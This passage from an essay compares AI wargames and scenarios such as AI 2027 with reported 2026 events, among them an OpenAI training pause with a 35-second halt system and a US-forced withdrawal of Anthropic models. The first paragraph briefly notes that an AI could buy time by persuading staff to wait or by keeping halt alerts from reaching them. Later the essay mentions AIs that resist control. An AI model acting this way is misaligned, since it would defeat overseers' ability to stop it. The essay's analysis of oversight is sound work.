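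OpenAI has since resumed training without live internet access, and its agents now use an offline copy of web material instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A central system can also now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is far quicker than two and a half hours, but somebody must first give the order. An AI could still gain time by persuading staff to wait or by keeping the alert from reaching them.

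### A government that stepped in

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that same month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

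Government teams in Intelligence Rising usually reacted late and often left the final decision on deployment to the companies. They very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the US government powers over private industry for national security. The facilitators attributed this to the political and economic power that AI companies had gained by late in the game. In reality, the government used a tool it already had while AI was still well short of the game's final level.

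Events mostly did not match the games in speed and force, but the government was still reacting to models that a company had already released, as the players tended to do. The facilitators also noticed that governments that acted firmly on safety early in a game sometimes moved on to other goals later. Six months is too short to tell whether Washington will do the same.

The first turn of the European FlowGPT exercise is a closer match, because there too a government could restrict an advanced model by pressuring its developer. Pressure worked on Anthropic because the company could cut off its customers' access. It would have failed against a model whose weights anyone could download, which is the problem the ministers in the exercise faced in their second turn.

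In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", one of Anthropic's models. This is only loosely true. In the story, the government takes no direct part in OpenBrain's decisions until the joint committee of October 2027. The real government intervention came earlier and concerned models the public was already using.

It was also an easier test of human control than anything in those chapters. Anthropic complied, and a developer can withdraw a model from customers without erasing it or even switching it off. No AI tried to stay in service, so the case shows that the US government could control a company, which is only the first step in controlling an AI that resists.

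### Counting the misses

Resemblances are easy to find after the event. Suppose someone collects 50 specific incidents from these games and stories, and each has a 10% chance of resembling something in the news within a few years. They should expect about five matches, and the chance of at least one is over 99% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). A pause and a withdrawal that each loosely resemble something in a game are therefore weak evidence for the games as a method, and if they had matched nothing, that would have been weak evidence against it.

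AI 2027 did better than most scenarios by giving dates and numbers, which let its authors and critics debate what it got wrong as well as what it got right. Wargame organisers could do something similar for decisions about control by publishing, before the next incident, how often their players stopped a training run after a breach, how long they kept it stopped, and what persuaded them to restart it. They would have to use games played before September 2026, or players who hadn't heard of OpenAI's pause, because players who know about it may copy it.
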